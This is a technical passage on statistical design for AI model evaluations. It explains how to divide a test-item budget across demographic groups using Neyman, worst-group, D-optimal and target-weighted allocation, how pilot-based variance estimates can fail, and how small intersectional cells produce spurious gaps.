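Minimizing a sum can leave one group with a much less precise estimate than the others. An evaluator who has promised a usable figure for every group may prefer to minimize the largest of the variances $s_k^2/n_k$. This is a minimax-variance design, like the one that Zhang and colleagues seek for treatment assignment, but it is far easier to compute here. If one group's variance were larger than the rest, moving items to that group would reduce the maximum, so at the best split all the variances are equal. That requires

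$$n_k \propto s_k^2,$$

and each group's estimate then has variance $\sum_j s_j^2/n$. Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues (2015), in *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, and Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2026), in *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation*, both use it as the ideal against which they judge methods that have to learn the variances along the way.

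In the example, the four groups get 306, 434, 545 and 715 items, which gives every group's error rate a standard error of 1.7 points. With an equal split, group 4's standard error is 2.0 points, and the evaluator would need about 2,860 items in total, still split equally, to reduce it to 1.7.

With three or more groups, the same split usually also minimizes the variance of the worst pairwise gap. It gives every group's estimate the same variance, so every gap has variance $2\sum_j s_j^2/n$. To prove this is the smallest possible maximum, we can use a weighted average of the gap variances, with weights chosen so that the gaps involving each group $k$ have total weight proportional to $s_k^2$. By the weighted rule, this average is smallest when $n_k \propto \sqrt{s_k^2}\,s_k = s_k^2$, which is the same split. The largest gap variance is never below the average, so no other split can make it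 smaller.

Such weights don't exist if one group's variance exceeds the sum of all the others, because every gap that includes this group also includes another one. Three groups with error rates of 50%, 5% and 5% are an example. The evaluator should then divide the items between the noisy group and all the others together in the ratio

$$s_1 : \sqrt{s_2^2 + \dots + s_K^2}$$

and divide the others' items in proportion to $s_k^2$. For those three groups, this assigns 62% of the items to the noisy group instead of 72%, and the variance of the worst gap falls by about 5%. With only two groups, the formula reduces to Neyman allocation.

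Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2025), in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, connect the two goals through a family of rules. The evaluator chooses a number $p$ and minimizes the sum of the group variances, each raised to the power $p$. The best split is

$$n_k \propto s_k^{\,2p/(p+1)}.$$

At $p=1$ this is Neyman allocation, and as $p$ grows, the split approaches one where group $k$'s share is proportional to $s_k^2$. An evaluator who finds Neyman allocation too lenient and the large-$p$ limit too extreme could take $p=2$, which makes the share proportional to $s_k^{4/3}$.

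### D-optimality

Several of the trial designs in the previous section are D-optimal, and this criterion can give a surprising answer. If the evaluator applies it to the group means, the covariance matrix has the variances $s_k^2/n_k$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its determinant is the product

$$\prod_k \frac{s_k^2}{n_k} = \frac{\prod_k s_k^2}{\prod_k n_k}.$$

The numerator doesn't depend on the split, so the evaluator only has to make the product of the $n_k$ as large as possible. Equal numbers in each group do this whatever the variances, because halving a small variance shrinks a product of variances by the same factor as halving a large one. Frieri's design for three averages assigns a third of the patients to each for the same reason.

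For a single gap, D-optimality gives Neyman allocation, because the covariance matrix has just one entry, the variance of the gap, and Neyman allocation minimizes it. For the full set of gaps among three or more groups, the D-optimal split lies between the equal split and Neyman allocation. In the example, it is about 442, 491, 519 and 548.

*Optimal allocation of sample size for randomization-based inference from $2^K$ factorial designs* (Ravichandran, Pashley and colleagues, 2023) proves corresponding results for experiments that combine several two-level treatments. Minimizing the summed variance of the effects gives group sizes proportional to $s_k$, D-optimality gives equal sizes, and E-optimality gives sizes proportional to $s_k^2$. If all groups have the same variance, all three criteria give equal sizes.

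D-optimality is a poor choice for comparisons with a reference group. *Optimal experimental designs for treatment contrasts in heteroscedastic models with covariates* (2019) notes that it tends not to prioritize the comparisons of interest, such as those between each treatment and a placebo. An evaluator who uses it won't give the reference group the extra test items that these comparisons need.

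### Unequal costs and limited supply

The evaluator may have to pay more for an item from one group than from another, for example because annotators who speak the language are hard to find. Suppose an item from group $k$ costs $c_k$ and the total budget is fixed. The weighted rule becomes

$$n_k \propto \frac{\sqrt{w_k}\,s_k}{\sqrt{c_k}},$$

because the benefit per dollar now has to be equal across groups. A group whose items cost four times as much gets half as many, and the evaluator still spends twice as much on it.

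Suppose two groups both have error rates near 50%, test items cost \$1 each for the first group and \$4 each for the second, and the budget is \$1,000. Under the rule, we buy 333 items for the first group and 167 for the second, and the estimated gap has a standard error of 4.7 points. The standard error is 5.0 points if we instead buy 200 items for each group or spend \$500 on each.

When costs differ between groups, D-optimality on the group means leads to equal spending on each group, so $n_k \propto 1/c_k$. The worst-group rule stays at $n_k \propto s_k^2$ because it requires equal precision for every group regardless of cost. Higher prices reduce all the groups' sample sizes by the same factor.

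These formulas assume that the evaluator can buy items from a chosen group. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) studies the harder case in which each source supplies a mixture of groups and preselecting people by group may not be cheap. Its example is a \$1,000 budget for collecting data from an urban and a rural clinic. An evaluator who samples from user traffic has this problem if the only way to find minority users is to sample everyone and ask which group they belong to.

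A group may have fewer items than the rule assigns to it. If only 300 are available for group 4, the evaluator should use all of them and divide the other 1,700 among groups 1 to 3 by the same rule, which gives 483, 574 and 643. The standard error of the gap between groups 1 and 4 is then 3.0 points. Ravichandran and colleagues use a procedure that handles such limits and produces whole numbers. It starts each group at its minimum, then repeatedly adds one item to the group where it reduces the total variance most. For Neyman allocation, that is the group with the largest $s_k^2/\big(n_k(n_k+1)\big)$ among those with items left.

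### Weighting groups by their share of users

The rules for gaps ignore how many users each group has, while the rule for the overall average may leave small groups with very imprecise estimates. Dang, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Target-Weighted Neyman Allocation*, propose a compromise for experiments whose results will guide decisions in another population. They want to know the effect of a treatment in each group, and they minimize

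$$\sum_k q_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\tau_k - \tau_k)^2\big],$$

where $\tau_k$ is the true effect in group $k$, $\hat\tau_k$ is its estimate, and $q_k$ is the group's share of the population where the treatment will be used. This is the expected squared error for a randomly chosen user when the evaluator uses the estimate for that user's own group.

The solution takes two steps. Let $s_{1k}$ and $s_{0k}$ be the standard deviations in group $k$ with and without the treatment. Within the group, Neyman allocation divides the participants between the arms in the ratio $s_{1k} : s_{0k}$. With $m_k$ participants, the variance of the group's effect is then $(s_{1k}+s_{0k})^2/m_k$. Across groups, the weighted rule with $w_k = q_k$ gives

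$$m_k \propto \sqrt{q_k}\,(s_{1k} + s_{0k}).$$

The square root appears because each additional test example reduces the variance of a group's estimate by less than the one before. The rule for the overall average uses the share $q_k$ without a square root because each group's error is multiplied by $q_k$ before it is squared.

In the paper's two-group example, the first group makes up 80% of users and has a standard deviation of 1 in both arms. The second makes up 20% and has a standard deviation of 4 in both arms. The rule allocates participants in proportion to $\sqrt{0.8}\times 2 \approx 1.79$ for the first group and $\sqrt{0.2}\times 8 \approx 3.58$ for the second, so one third come from the first group and two thirds from the second. The expected error is 28.8 divided by the total number of participants. The numerator rises to 32 with an equal split, and also with a split in proportion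 to the standard deviations, which puts 80% of the participants in the second group. It rises to 68 with a split by user share.

If the evaluator has only a rough idea of the user shares, averaging over the possibilities leads to the same rule with the average shares. If the shares are completely unknown, the worst case is a population made up entirely of the group with the least precise estimate. Guarding against it means equalizing the variances, so

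$$m_k \propto (s_{1k}+s_{0k})^2.$$

This is the worst-group rule from above, and its expected error is the same for every mix of users. Protecting against the worst case can greatly increase the error for the actual mix. In the two-group example, the rule puts 94% of participants in the second group and lowers the worst-case figure from 96 to 68, but if users are actually divided 80/20, it raises the figure from 28.8 to 68. In a five-group example where the most common groups were also the most variable, Dang and colleagues calculate that worst-case protection increased the error by only 1.9%.

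To compare two models across groups, an evaluator can treat the new model as the treatment and the old one as the control. Each $\tau_k$ is then the change in the pass rate for group $k$, and if every item goes to only one model, the formula applies as it stands. If both models answer every item, there are no arms to divide. The evaluator should replace $s_{1k}+s_{0k}$ with the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' scores on the same item. For pass/fail scores, the variance of this difference is

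$$d_k - \tau_k^2,$$

where $d_k$ is the share of items on which exactly one of the models passes. Suppose the models have equal pass rates but disagree on 10% of one group's items and 40% of another's. The second standard deviation is twice the first, so the second group should get twice as many items if the groups have equal numbers of users.

The user shares matter here because Dang and colleagues want an accurate estimate of the change for each user's group. If the goal is to estimate how much the new model narrows the gap between two groups, the split doesn't depend on the shares. Each group's number of items is then proportional to $s_{1k}+s_{0k}$ or, with paired answers, to the standard deviation of the score difference.

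### The 2,000 items under each rule

For a single model, the target-weighted rule is $n_k \propto \sqrt{q_k}\,s_k$. The table compares it with the other splits in the four-group example, with all standard errors in percentage points.

| Rule | Items for groups 1 to 4 | Gap between groups 1 and 4 | Least precise gap | Least precise group | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, $q$ | 1,400 / 300 / 200 / 100 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
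| Survey version of Neyman, $q\,s$ | 1,287 / 328 / 245 / 140 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Target-weighted, $\sqrt{q}\,s$ | 812 / 447 / 409 / 332 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Comparison with group 1 | 599 / 412 / 461 / 528 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Equal | 500 / 500 / 500 / 500 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Neyman, $s$ | 396 / 471 / 528 / 605 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Worst group, $s^2$ | 306 / 434 / 545 / 715 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

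Replacing proportional allocation with an equal split, Neyman allocation or the worst-group rule roughly halves the standard error of the gap between groups 1 and 4, from 4.7 to about 2.4 points. With proportional allocation, an evaluator would need about 7,200 items for the same precision. The choice among the other three rules barely affects this standard error, even though group 4 gets anywhere from 500 to 715 items.

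The target-weighted split is a reasonable choice for an evaluator who will report both the overall error rate and the gaps. Compared with proportional allocation, it raises the standard error of the average by less than 0.1 points and lowers that of the gap by about 2 points. The worst-group rule is mainly useful when the evaluator will report each group's error rate with a confidence interval.

### What an equal split costs

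With $n/2$ items in each of two groups, the variance of the gap is $2(s_1^2+s_2^2)/n$, while the minimum is $(s_1+s_2)^2/n$. The excess, as a fraction of the minimum, is

$$\frac{2(s_1^2+s_2^2) - (s_1+s_2)^2}{(s_1+s_2)^2} = \frac{(s_1-s_2)^2}{(s_1+s_2)^2}.$$

This fraction can't exceed 1, so an equal split at most doubles the minimum variance, which puts the standard error at most 41% above its minimum. Any other fixed split has a larger worst-case increase, as Florence Kondylis and John Loeser note in the World Bank's *You're probably doing it right*. A 70/30 split can more than triple the variance if the evaluator is wrong about which group varies more.

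For error rates, the loss depends mostly on the ratio between the two groups' rates:

| Error rates of the two groups | Neyman share for the group with more errors | Excess variance of an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 52% | 0.2% |
| 10% and 20% | 57% | 2% |
| 10% and 30% | 60% | 4% |
| 1% and 2% | 58% | 3% |
| 5% and 30% | 68% | 13% |
| 1% and 10% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 90% | 66% |

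At the error rates most accuracy benchmarks produce, knowing the variances helps an evaluator very little. With more than two groups, an equal split raises the summed variance above its minimum by a fraction equal to the squared coefficient of variation of the $s_k$ (their variance divided by the square of their mean). In the four-group example, this is 2.3%.

In *Measures of Disparity and their Efficient Estimation*, Singh and Chunara (2023) also find that sampling groups equally typically performs well when nothing is known about the groups in advance. They derive the number of samples per group for a broad class of disparity measures, including those used to assess the fairness of model outputs, and validate their methods on two nationwide surveys and a prediction model.

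An equal split is wasteful only when failures are rare in one group and much more common in the other. Chandereng and colleagues discuss a trial that compared heart procedures at hospitals with and without on-site surgery, where investigators expected about 0.8% of patients to die within six weeks. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 0.4 points, so the calculation used similar rates, about 0.8% and 1.2%. The best ratio was 1.22 to 1, and an equal split would have lost about 1% in efficiency. The investigators assigned three times as many patients to the hospitals without on-site surgery, partly to train surgeons, and lost 21% in efficiency. An evaluator of jailbreaks or dangerous medical advice could lose as much efficiency with an equal split if the model fails ten times as often for one group as for the other.

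Scores on a continuous scale can also differ more in variability between groups than pass/fail outcomes usually do. Pin and colleagues simulated a trial with 350 patients in which the standard deviation was four times as large in one arm. The trial detected the effect 89.0% of the time with equal arms, 95.1% with twice as many patients in the more variable arm, and 96.4% with four times as many, which was the optimal ratio. Putting twice as many patients in the less variable arm reduced the detection rate to 76.2%, so an evaluator who departs from an equal split needs to know which group is more variable. Differences this large also occur in real data. Kondylis and Loeser examined business profits in seven microfinance trials. The best share for the treatment arm ranged from 52% to 81%, and equal arms increased the standard error by at most 18% compared with the best split.

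### Detecting a gap and measuring its size

Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of a gap, but it doesn't always give the best chance of detecting one. Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2011), in *Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?*, show that the usual argument for it relies on a normal approximation that breaks down when the gap is large relative to its standard error. When the gap is small, the two pass rates are nearly equal, and so are their variances, which makes an equal split best. For larger gaps, they derive a different optimum, which is usually close to an equal split. With pass rates of 70% and 90%, this optimum gives the group with the lower pass rate 53.5% of the sample, compared with 60.4% under Neyman allocation. In exact calculations with 500 subjects, equal groups usually did slightly better than Neyman allocation.

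Pin and colleagues are more favorable to unequal splits, but the gain they report for pass/fail outcomes is also small. In a simulated trial with 60 patients and success rates of 5% and 30%, a 2:1 split favoring the more variable arm raised the chance of detection from 80.0% to 81.5%. Kondylis and Loeser calculate that, when one group's rate is 5%, the best split adds at most 3.9 percentage points with 100 observations and 1.7 with 400. When outcomes are pass/fail, groups with very different variances also have large performance gaps, which are easy to detect anyway. Neyman allocation is easier to justify when the evaluator already expects a gap and wants to know how big it is.

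The best split also changes if the evaluator reports the ratio of two error rates instead of their difference. In large samples, the variance of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

$$\frac{1-p_1}{p_1 n_1} + \frac{1-p_2}{p_2 n_2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are now error rates. The best split is therefore $n_k \propto \sqrt{(1-p_k)/p_k}$, which favors the group with fewer errors. With failure rates of 1% and 10%, the group with the 1% rate should get 77% of the items if the evaluator wants the ratio, but only 25% if the evaluator wants the difference. Using the split for the difference to estimate the ratio results in about 2.4 times the minimum variance. An equal split is 25% above the minimum for the difference and 29% above it for the ratio, so an evaluator who plans to report both has good reason to stay close to equal numbers even when failures are rare.

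## Estimating the variances with a pilot

An evaluator rarely knows the groups' standard deviations before testing but can estimate them from a pilot, a small first sample. Economists seldom use pilots this way. In *When and How to Pilot*, Yamin (2026) writes that researchers reported a pilot for 991 of the 10,905 trials registered with the American Economic Association from 2016 to 2025, and reported using it to set arm sizes for only 24. This may be for the best, because a small pilot can easily make the split worse.

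### The plug-in rule and how it fails

The evaluator usually tests the same number of pilot items from each group, calculates the standard deviation of each group's outcomes, and uses these estimates in the Neyman formula as if they were the true values. This is called the plug-in rule, or feasible Neyman allocation. With a large pilot, it works almost as well as knowing the variances.

Splitthe budget using variances estimated from a small pilot, and the result can be badly wrong when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 2% of one group's items and 10% of another's. The best split for estimating the gap then gives the second group 68% of the items. With 20 pilot items per group, the chance of seeing no failures in the first group is $0.98^{20}$, or 67%. If that happens, the group's estimated variance is zero and the formula assigns it no further items. In about 63% of such pilots,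 exactly one group has no failures, and the other group gets the whole remaining budget. The evaluator would need 149 pilot items from the first group for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Paired comparisons have the same problem. If both models answer every item, the pilot has to estimate the standard deviation of the difference between their scores. When two models disagree on 5% of items, a 20-item pilot has a 36% chance of including no disagreements.

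A wrong split costs little near the optimum and a lot near the extremes. If the best share for one group is $\pi^*$ and the evaluator gives it $\pi$, Yamin's formula for the excess variance of the gap, as a fraction of the minimum, is

$$\frac{(\pi-\pi^*)^2}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

When an equal split is best, giving one group 60% of the budget raises the variance by 4%, 70% raises it by 19%, and 90% raises it by 178%.

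### When an equal split does better

In most theory about pilots, the pilot grows with the main sample, so the errors in the estimated variances eventually vanish. Cai and Rafi (2024), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, instead keep the pilot at a fixed size while the main sample grows without limit, so these errors continue to matter. They study two arms of a trial, but the results apply equally to two groups of test items.

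They prove that the plug-in rule gives a less precise estimate than an equal split whenever the two standard deviations are similar enough. With normally distributed outcomes, this happens when the ratio of the standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43 for a pilot of 20 in total, or between 0.81 and 1.23 for a pilot of 50. Error rates of 10% and 20% give a ratio of 0.75.

The range is wider when outcomes have heavy tails, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of the variance. For one strongly skewed distribution, it was 0.49 to 2.22 with a pilot of 20. The usual measure of heavy tails is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution. For a pass/fail outcome with failure rate $p$ it is

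$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 3,$$

which is about 8 at a failure rate of 10% and 48 at 2%. Rare failures are therefore heavy-tailed in the sense that matters here, even though every outcome is 0 or 1.

Compared with an equal split, the plug-in rule can at best halve the variance, but it can also increase it without limit. In Cai and Rafi's simulations with equal variances and a pilot of 20, the rule raised the mean squared error by 2.9% for normal outcomes and by 17 to 26% for heavier-tailed ones. With a pilot of 50, the increases were 1.5% and 6 to 13%. Their version of the rule returns to an equal split if either estimated variance is zero, so these increases come from noise in nonzero estimates.

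They also looked at ten completed field experiments and asked whether a plug-in split would have helped. In nine of them, the arms had similar variances for most outcomes, so it probably would not have helped. The tenth offered savings accounts to bank clients in the Philippines, and for one outcome the standard deviation in one arm was 3.13 times that in the other. But a few clients had very large changes in savings, and the pilot would have needed about 475 people for the plug-in rule to beat an equal split.

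For pass/fail outcomes, a standard large-sample approximation gives the number of pilot items per group at which the plug-in rule breaks even with an equal split:

$$m \approx \frac{s_1 s_2}{(s_1-s_2)^2}\cdot\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{s_1^2}+\frac{1}{s_2^2}-8\right).$$

With error rates of 10% and 15%, this is about 90 items per group, and an equal split makes the variance of the estimated gap only 0.8% higher than the best split would. The approximation is too optimistic if the evaluator expects fewer than about ten failures in either group.

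### A rule that moves only as far as the pilot allows

Yamin proposes a compromise called the Conditional Minimax Regret rule. A split's regret is the variance of its estimate minus the lowest variance any split could have achieved. The rule picks the split with the smallest worst-case regret across all pairs of standard deviations that are still plausible after the pilot. For two groups and outcomes between 0 and 1, the calculation takes four steps.

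1. Compute a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation. With $m$ pilot items in the group and an estimate $\hat s$, the interval is
$$\hat s \pm \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\alpha)}{m-1}},$$
where $\alpha = 0.05$ gives 95% confidence that both intervals are correct. Cut the interval off at 0 and at 0.5, since no outcome between 0 and 1 can have a larger standard deviation.
2. Take the midpoint of each interval.
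3. Put the midpoints into the Neyman formula.
4. Compute a bound on the regret. If the intervals run from $l_1$ to $u_1$ and from $l_2$ to $u_2$, the bound is
$$\frac{(u_1u_2-l_1l_2)^2}{(u_1+l_1)(u_2+l_2)},$$
divided by the number of items in the main sample.

Suppose a pilot of 200 items per group finds 4 failures in one group and 20 in the other. The estimated standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.30, and the margin is 0.21. After the cut-offs, the intervals are 0 to 0.35 and 0.09 to 0.5, with midpoints 0.175 and 0.295. The second group gets 63% of the main sample, compared with 68% under the plug-in rule. If the estimates are exactly right, this split loses about 1%, while an equal split loses 13%. The bound is 0.15 divided by the number of main items, compared with 0.25 divided by the same number for an equal split without a pilot.

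The midpoints work because the regret is largest when one group's variability is at the top of its interval and the other's is at the bottom. There are two such cases, and the midpoint split makes the regret equal in both, so any change to the split that reduces it in one case increases it in the other.

The cut-offs make the rule cautious. If neither interval reaches 0 or 0.5, each midpoint is just the estimate, and the rule gives the same split as the plug-in rule. This requires at least 142 pilot items per group. With 20 per group, both intervals always run from 0 to 0.5, so the rule splits the budget equally whatever the pilot results are.

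Yamin compared the rules in simulations based on four published field experiments. The table shows how much the average variance exceeded the minimum in three of the nine designs. The default is the best split when nothing is known about the variances.

| Design | Rule | Pilot of 30 | Pilot of 100 | Pilot of 250 | Pilot of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms | Default | 0.84% | 0.84% | 0.84% | 0.84% |
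| | Plug-in | infinite | infinite | 1.14% | 0.48% |
| | Cautious | 0.84% | 0.84% | 0.47% | 0.44% |
| Four treatments and a control | Default | 1.76% | 1.76% | 1.76% | 1.76% |
| | Plug-in | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0.41% |
| | Cautious | 1.76% | 1.76% | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Two arms for each gender | Default | 5.59% | 5.59% | 5.59% | 5.59% |
| | Plug-in | 72.13% | 26.01% | 9.27% | 3.86% |
| | Cautious | 5.59% | 5.59% | 5.38% | 2.94% |

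An infinite entry means that at least one of 500 simulated pilots led the plug-in rule to assign nobody to an arm. The table's two-arm design is close to an evaluator's problem. It uses an experiment in which employers called back 9.7% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.4% of otherwise similar applicants with Black-sounding names. With a pilot of 30, the plug-in rule reduced the average chance of detecting an effect from 80% to 50%. Across all designs and pilot sizes, the cautious rule's average loss was at most 0.09 percentage points above the default's.

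With four treatments and a control, the default gives the control a third of the sample and each treatment a sixth. In the design with two genders, the aim is the average effect over everyone, so the default samples each gender in proportion to its share of the population. Equal numbers are a better default for measuring the gap between groups. The cautious rule has no simple formula for more than two groups, but Yamin provides R and Python code for designs with several arms or strata.

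The distribution-free intervals in the first step are very wide. If a pilot of 50 items per group finds no failures in one group and 15 in the other, the rule gives the second group only 56% of the budget, although most evaluators would conclude that it needs far more items than the first. For pass/fail outcomes, Yamin also derives narrower intervals from the exact distribution of the number of failures. In the design with four treatments and a control, these reduced the loss with a pilot of 100 from 1.76% to 1.21%. But in the callback design they raised it from 0.84% to 2.10%, so narrower intervals are not clearly better when the outcome is rare.

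### How large the pilot should be

For a total budget of $n$ observations, Yamin recommends a pilot of about $n^{2/3}$, divided equally among the groups. That is 100 observations out of 1,000, or 400 out of 8,000. With the cautious rule, a pilot of this size comes within a constant factor of the best worst-case performance of any equally divided pilot. The constant could be large, though, and a pilot of 100 hardly changed the split in most of the simulations.

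The recommendation weighs the better split that a larger pilot gives against the observations it uses up. An evaluator often loses little to the pilot, because pilot items tested on the same model with the same scoring can count toward the final result. The main constraint is then that no group can end up with fewer items than it had in the pilot. If the evaluator uses half the budget for a pilot divided equally between two groups, the second half can still bring either group's final share anywhere between 25% and 75%. That range is wide enough whenever one standard deviation is at most three times the other, and error rates of 1% and 10% give a ratio of about three. An evaluator who can keep the pilot data should therefore probably run a much larger pilot than $n^{2/3}$.

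### Minimum shares and shrunken variances

A simpler way to protect against a bad pilot is to set a minimum share for each group. This prevents the plug-in rule from dropping a group altogether, but a fixed limit can still allow large losses. Yamin tested the rule with each arm's share kept between 10% and 90%, and with a pilot of 30 it still lost 65% in the callback design.

The two-stage version of Target-Weighted Neyman Allocation, a method Dang and colleagues designed to estimate a treatment's effect in each group, has several safeguards. Every group gets at least 1% of the main sample, and each arm within a group gets at least 5% of that group's participants. No estimated standard deviation may fall below 0.05. If an arm has fewer than three pilot observations in a group, the method uses a pooled estimate from the whole pilot.

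A more robust variant also pulls in extreme outcomes and shrinks each variance toward the pooled one. With $m$ pilot observations in a cell, the shrunken variance is

$$\frac{m}{m+5}\,\hat s^2 + \frac{5}{m+5}\,\hat s_{\text{pooled}}^2,$$

so the pooled value has a weight of 20% at 20 observations and about 5% at 100. Their pooled value comes from the median distance between an outcome and the median outcome. This makes sense for continuous scores, but it is zero for pass/fail outcomes whenever fewer than half the items fail, and the method would then treat every failure as an outlier.

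An evaluator with pass/fail data can keep the shrinkage and use the ordinary pooled variance. Suppose 20 pilot items per group contain no failures in one group and 2 in the other. The plug-in rule assigns all the remaining items to the second group. With shrinkage, the estimated standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.29, and the second group gets 75%, close to the 68% that would be best if the true failure rates were 2% and 10%.

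Dang and colleagues tested their method in simulations with five groups and two arms. With a pilot of 1,000 and a main sample of 5,000, the method's error was nearly identical to the ideal split's in all seven scenarios. When the most common groups were also the most variable, the error was 31% lower than with equal group sizes. The standard deviations in that scenario ranged from 0.7 to 2.3, a wider spread than most pass/fail evaluations would have.

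These gains depend on a large pilot. With a pilot of 100, or about 10 people per combination of group and arm, simpler rules sometimes did better. Increasing the pilot from 100 to 1,000 reduced average regret by 93.5%. The robust variant did not help in three further tests with pilots of 500. In one, based on data about infants, it reduced the error by only 3% relative to equal groups, compared with 12% for the ordinary version.

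### Choosing one item at a time

An evaluator who gets each score immediately can update the split after every item instead of relying on a single pilot. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, developed a method for doing this when the goal is an overall average, such as a model's error rate on a large pool of examples. Their method starts with at least two items per group and then repeats the same steps:

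- For each group, it calculates a probability distribution of plausible variances from the results so far and draws one value at random.
- It calculates how much one more item from each group would reduce the variance of the final estimate if the drawn values were true. For a group with $N_k$ examples in the pool, $n_k$ of them already tested, and a drawn variance $\tilde s_k^2$, the reduction is proportional to
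$$\frac{N_k^2\,\tilde s_k^2}{n_k(n_k+1)}.$$
- It tests an item from the group with the largest reduction.

This is a form of Thompson sampling, a general method for making repeated decisions under uncertainty. A group with few results has a wide distribution, so one of its random draws will eventually be large and the group will get another item. A group with no failures at the start can therefore still get more items, while the plug-in rule would give it none.

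One test divided a pool of online comments into five bins by how confident a text classifier was. These bins are not demographic groups, but the allocation problem is the same. The classifier's error rate ranged from 2.1% in the most confident bin to 31.2% in the least confident. With budgets from 100 to 2,000 labels, TS-Neyman's mean squared error was never more than 8% above that of the ideal split, while an equal split's was 1 to 21% above it. A two-stage plug-in rule with a very small pilot had an error 32% above the ideal at the smallest budget and almost 16 times the ideal at the largest. The gap grew because the ideal split's error kept falling as labels were added, while the rule's sample from a bin it had wrongly neglected stayed small.

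Continuous scores need much less protection against poor variance estimates. In simulations with normal or uniform outcomes, five initial observations per group were enough to bring a plug-in rule that updates after every item within 2% of the ideal. The very poor results occurred with two initial observations or when failures were rare.

When measuring gaps between groups, the evaluator should leave out $N_k^2$, because a group's importance doesn't depend on its size. Morikawa and colleagues warn that optimizing a single average can leave small or low-variance groups with very little data, and they recommend minimum quotas for each group. The method suits automatically scored benchmarks better than human annotation, because annotators usually work in batches and the analysis assumes that each result arrives before the evaluator makes the next choice.

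### What adaptive sampling does to the final estimate

Letting early results determine the sample sizes can bias the final estimate. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 items from a group with a true failure rate of 2%, and adds 480 more only if at least one of them fails. Two thirds of the time, the evaluator stops and reports a rate of zero. Over many repetitions, the reported rate averages 0.7%. The group looks safer than it is because the additional testing corrects only the pilots that overestimated the failure rate.

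Leaving the pilot out of the final estimate removes this bias. Cai and Rafi show that the main sample alone gives an unbiased estimate of the difference, even when a separate pilot determined the split. The usual standard error also remains valid if the evaluator calculates it from the actual group sizes, because the main items are independent of the pilot.

But discarding the pilot wastes data, and setting a minimum second-stage sample solves most of the problem. In the example, if the group still receives 200 more items after a pilot without failures, the reported rate averages 1.9%. For fully sequential sampling, Morikawa and colleagues prove that the estimated average converges to the true value and is approximately normal in large samples, with the same variance as if the evaluator had known the best split from the start. This result doesn't guarantee accurate intervals for a small group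 with only a few failures.

### When earlier evaluations can replace the pilot

A pilot is least informative when failures are rare in one group and common in another, which is also when splitting the test budget equally wastes the most of it. If a group's failure rate is 1%, the pilot needs about 300 items from that group to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Results for earlier models, by contrast, may already contain dozens of failures per group.

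The best split depends only on the ratio of the standard deviations, so it can remain useful even if the new model is much better. If the error rates fall from 2% and 20% to 1% and 10%, the second group's best share only moves from 74% to 75%. But the ratio can change a lot if the new model treats the groups differently. In the experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, a user biography made Claude 3 Opus much less accurate on science questions but did not significantly lower GPT-4's accuracy. Based on Claude's results, questions with the biography should get 69% of the items. Using that split on a model with no gap would raise the variance by 17%, while using an equal split on a model that behaved like Claude would raise it by 15%. Giving the questions with the biography 60% of the items limits the increase to about 4% in both cases.

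Earlier evaluations can reasonably replace the pilot if they used similar prompts and the same scoring, included at least ten failures in each group, and showed the same group to be much more variable across several recent models. If the ratio of the groups' standard deviations differs between evaluations, the evaluator can use the range of each group's past standard deviations as its interval in Yamin's rule and take the midpoints. The resulting split is still a sensible hedge, but the rule's guarantee no longer applies because past models are not a random sample that includes the new one.

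### How far to move from an equal split

For a gap between two groups, the evaluator should start with equal numbers and use up to half the budget before considering a change. If either group has had fewer than about ten failures, or the Neyman formula gives both groups between 40% and 60%, the evaluator should split the rest equally too. Within that range, even knowing the groups' variances exactly would reduce the variance of the estimated gap by at most 4%. If the formula gives a more extreme split, the evaluator should use the remaining items to move the totals toward the midpoint split, while still giving every group a substantial number of new items.

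## Handling many groups and their intersections

An AI system may work worst for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, so evaluators often want results for combinations of attributes. The combinations multiply quickly. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands form 40 combinations, or cells, and a budget of 2,000 items allows 50 per cell. If the model answers 80% of the items correctly, the accuracy measured in one cell has a standard error of

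$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057,$$

or 5.7 points. The gap between two particular cells has a standard error of 8 points.

Sampling error is a much bigger problem when an evaluator looks for the largest gap. Even if the true accuracy is 80% in every cell, some cells will score higher than others by chance. The observed gap between the best and worst cells will average about 24 points, and the worst cell's score will average about 68%. The table shows how this false gap grows as an evaluator divides the same 2,000 items into more cells.

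| Breakdown | Cells | Items per cell | Standard error per cell (points) | Average largest gap if no cells truly differ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Ethnicity | 5 | 400 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Sex and ethnicity | 10 | 200 | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| Ethnicity and age | 20 | 100 | 4.0 | 14.9 |
| All three | 40 | 50 | 5.7 | 24.4 |

These figures assume equal cells, but a random sample of users produces very unequal ones. If an ethnic group makes up 3% of users and an age band 10%, about three of the 2,000 items will come from women in both groups.

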